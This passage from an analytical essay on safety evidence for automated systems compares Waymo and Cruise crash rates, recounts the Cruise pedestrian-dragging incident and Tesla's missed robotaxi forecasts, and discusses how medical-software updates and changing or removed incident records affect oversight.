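| Cruise, driverless pilot | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless deployment | 63.9 |

Waymo had about 14 crashes in about a million pilot miles, so its true crash rate could have been anywhere from about half to one and a half times Uber's. Cruise had about 29 crashes in half a million pilot miles, enough to show that its rate was well above Uber's. Driverless companies may have reported minor bumps that an Uber driver would have ignored, but that doesn't explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo, because both had to follow the same reporting rules.

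Cruise's crash rate also shows no sign of improvement between its pilot and its wider deployment. The deployment had only about 16 crashes, so the true rate could have risen or fallen.

In 2021, General Motors told investors that Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. But in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators.

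General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report cited by *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). The forecast for 2030 can therefore no longer come true.

Koopman and Wagner's approach depends on close monitoring after release. Cruise's crash reports show that a regulator also has to trust what the developer says it found. If an operator omits the most worrying part of a crash from its report, more driving can add to the official record without making it more informative.

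### Tesla's dates

Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla are easier to check than his figure of 10 billion training miles, because many of them came with dates:

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | What happened by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not demonstrate the trip |
| April 2019 | Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service, and the drivers testing its new software had to supervise it |
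| January 2025 | A paid service without human supervision would start in Austin in June 2025 | A small service started that month, with a Tesla employee in each car |
| July 2025 | Tesla's robotaxis would probably serve half of the US population by the end of 2025 | The service covered only a few areas |

At the 2019 event, Tesla based its case on a new computer for the car and on the amount of data its customers' cars could supply. Neither provided a measured rate of improvement that investors could use to project a date.

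The Austin forecast is hard to score as right or wrong. It promised a service without supervision. The service opened on time, but with an employee in the car to watch the driving. In January 2026, Tesla began giving some rides there without an employee on board, but owners still had to supervise their own cars.

An observer with no prior opinion can estimate the chance that the next forecast will come true as

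(successes + 1)/(forecasts + 2)

This is a more general form of the formula Littlewood and Strigini gave for trusting a development method based on its record. The estimate is 17% if all four forecasts failed and 33% if Austin counts as a success. These figures are only a rough guide because the four are well-known examples rather than a complete list, but either would be far too low for the break-even case described earlier.

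Despite the missed date, Tesla may have made the system much better, but still not good enough to remove the driver. The delay matters to a safety case if the public bears extra risk until the improvement arrives. In the break-even case, early release prevents 100 more casualties than it causes if the better version arrives after three years. If that version comes a year late, early release causes 400 extra casualties and prevents only 200, a net increase of 200.

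Promised updates can arrive late, which is a good reason to keep a supervisor in the car. If the supervisor keeps the risk acceptable, a late update costs the company money and does much less harm to other people. But customers have to pay attention for longer than they expected, while using a system that may seem to need them less and less.

### Medical software after an update

The maker of Fibresolve, the lung-disease software described earlier, had to test its retrained model before release, so the promised change could be judged before patients depended on it. But the tests alone can't show whether the update helped patients.

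Medical developers can check whether an update improved their software more easily than car companies can, because they can run both versions on the same patient. Waymo cannot test two versions in the same crash on a real street. Suppose an old version of the brain-scan software finds 87% of blocked arteries and an update finds 90%. If a hospital uses the old version for one group of patients and the new version for another, it would need about 3,500 patients with blockages to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both versions read every scan, and for every 100 blockages the update finds five that the old version missed but misses two that the old version found, about 600 patients are enough.

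The hospital still has to find out which patients had a blockage, including the ones both versions missed, and check whether doctors acted on the better result. An update that finds three more blockages in every 100 will do little for those patients if the alert reaches the doctor after the treatment decision.

### Records that change or disappear

An industry can look safer when a failed programme closes. In San Francisco, Waymo and Cruise together had about 34 crashes per million miles. Without Cruise, the rate is 14, almost 60% lower, although neither company's cars have changed. Someone who saw only the industry-wide rate might attribute the drop to more data or better software.

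*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that harmful incidents involving autonomous vehicles rose about 1.9-fold from 2024 to 2025, while driverless miles rose about 3.3-fold. Incidents per mile therefore fell by roughly 40%. But the mileage is estimated from Waymo's own figures and a guess at its share of the market. Cruise had also stopped its robotaxi programme by then, and Waymo was expanding quickly, so some of the fall could come from a change in which companies were driving rather than from any system improving.

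*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found no clear trend in incidents per million miles from 2020 to 2024. It estimated that the rate fell by 0.023 each month, or about 1.4 over five years, which is large compared with the average rate of 1.67. However, if there were no real trend, there would still be a 27% chance of an estimate at least that far from zero. The incidents also came from several places, while the mileage covered only California.

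POGO, an American watchdog group, has preserved operational testing documents that the Pentagon's test office removed from public view. Reviewers who can't see old test results are less likely to find out whether earlier promises were kept.

The test office has also lost most of its staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that a reorganisation begun in May 2025 cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active projects in a fast-track programme for developing and fielding weapons. The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such programmes to avoid tests required by law. If the weakest projects go untested, the share of tested systems that meet their reliability targets could rise even if military equipment as a whole has become less reliable.
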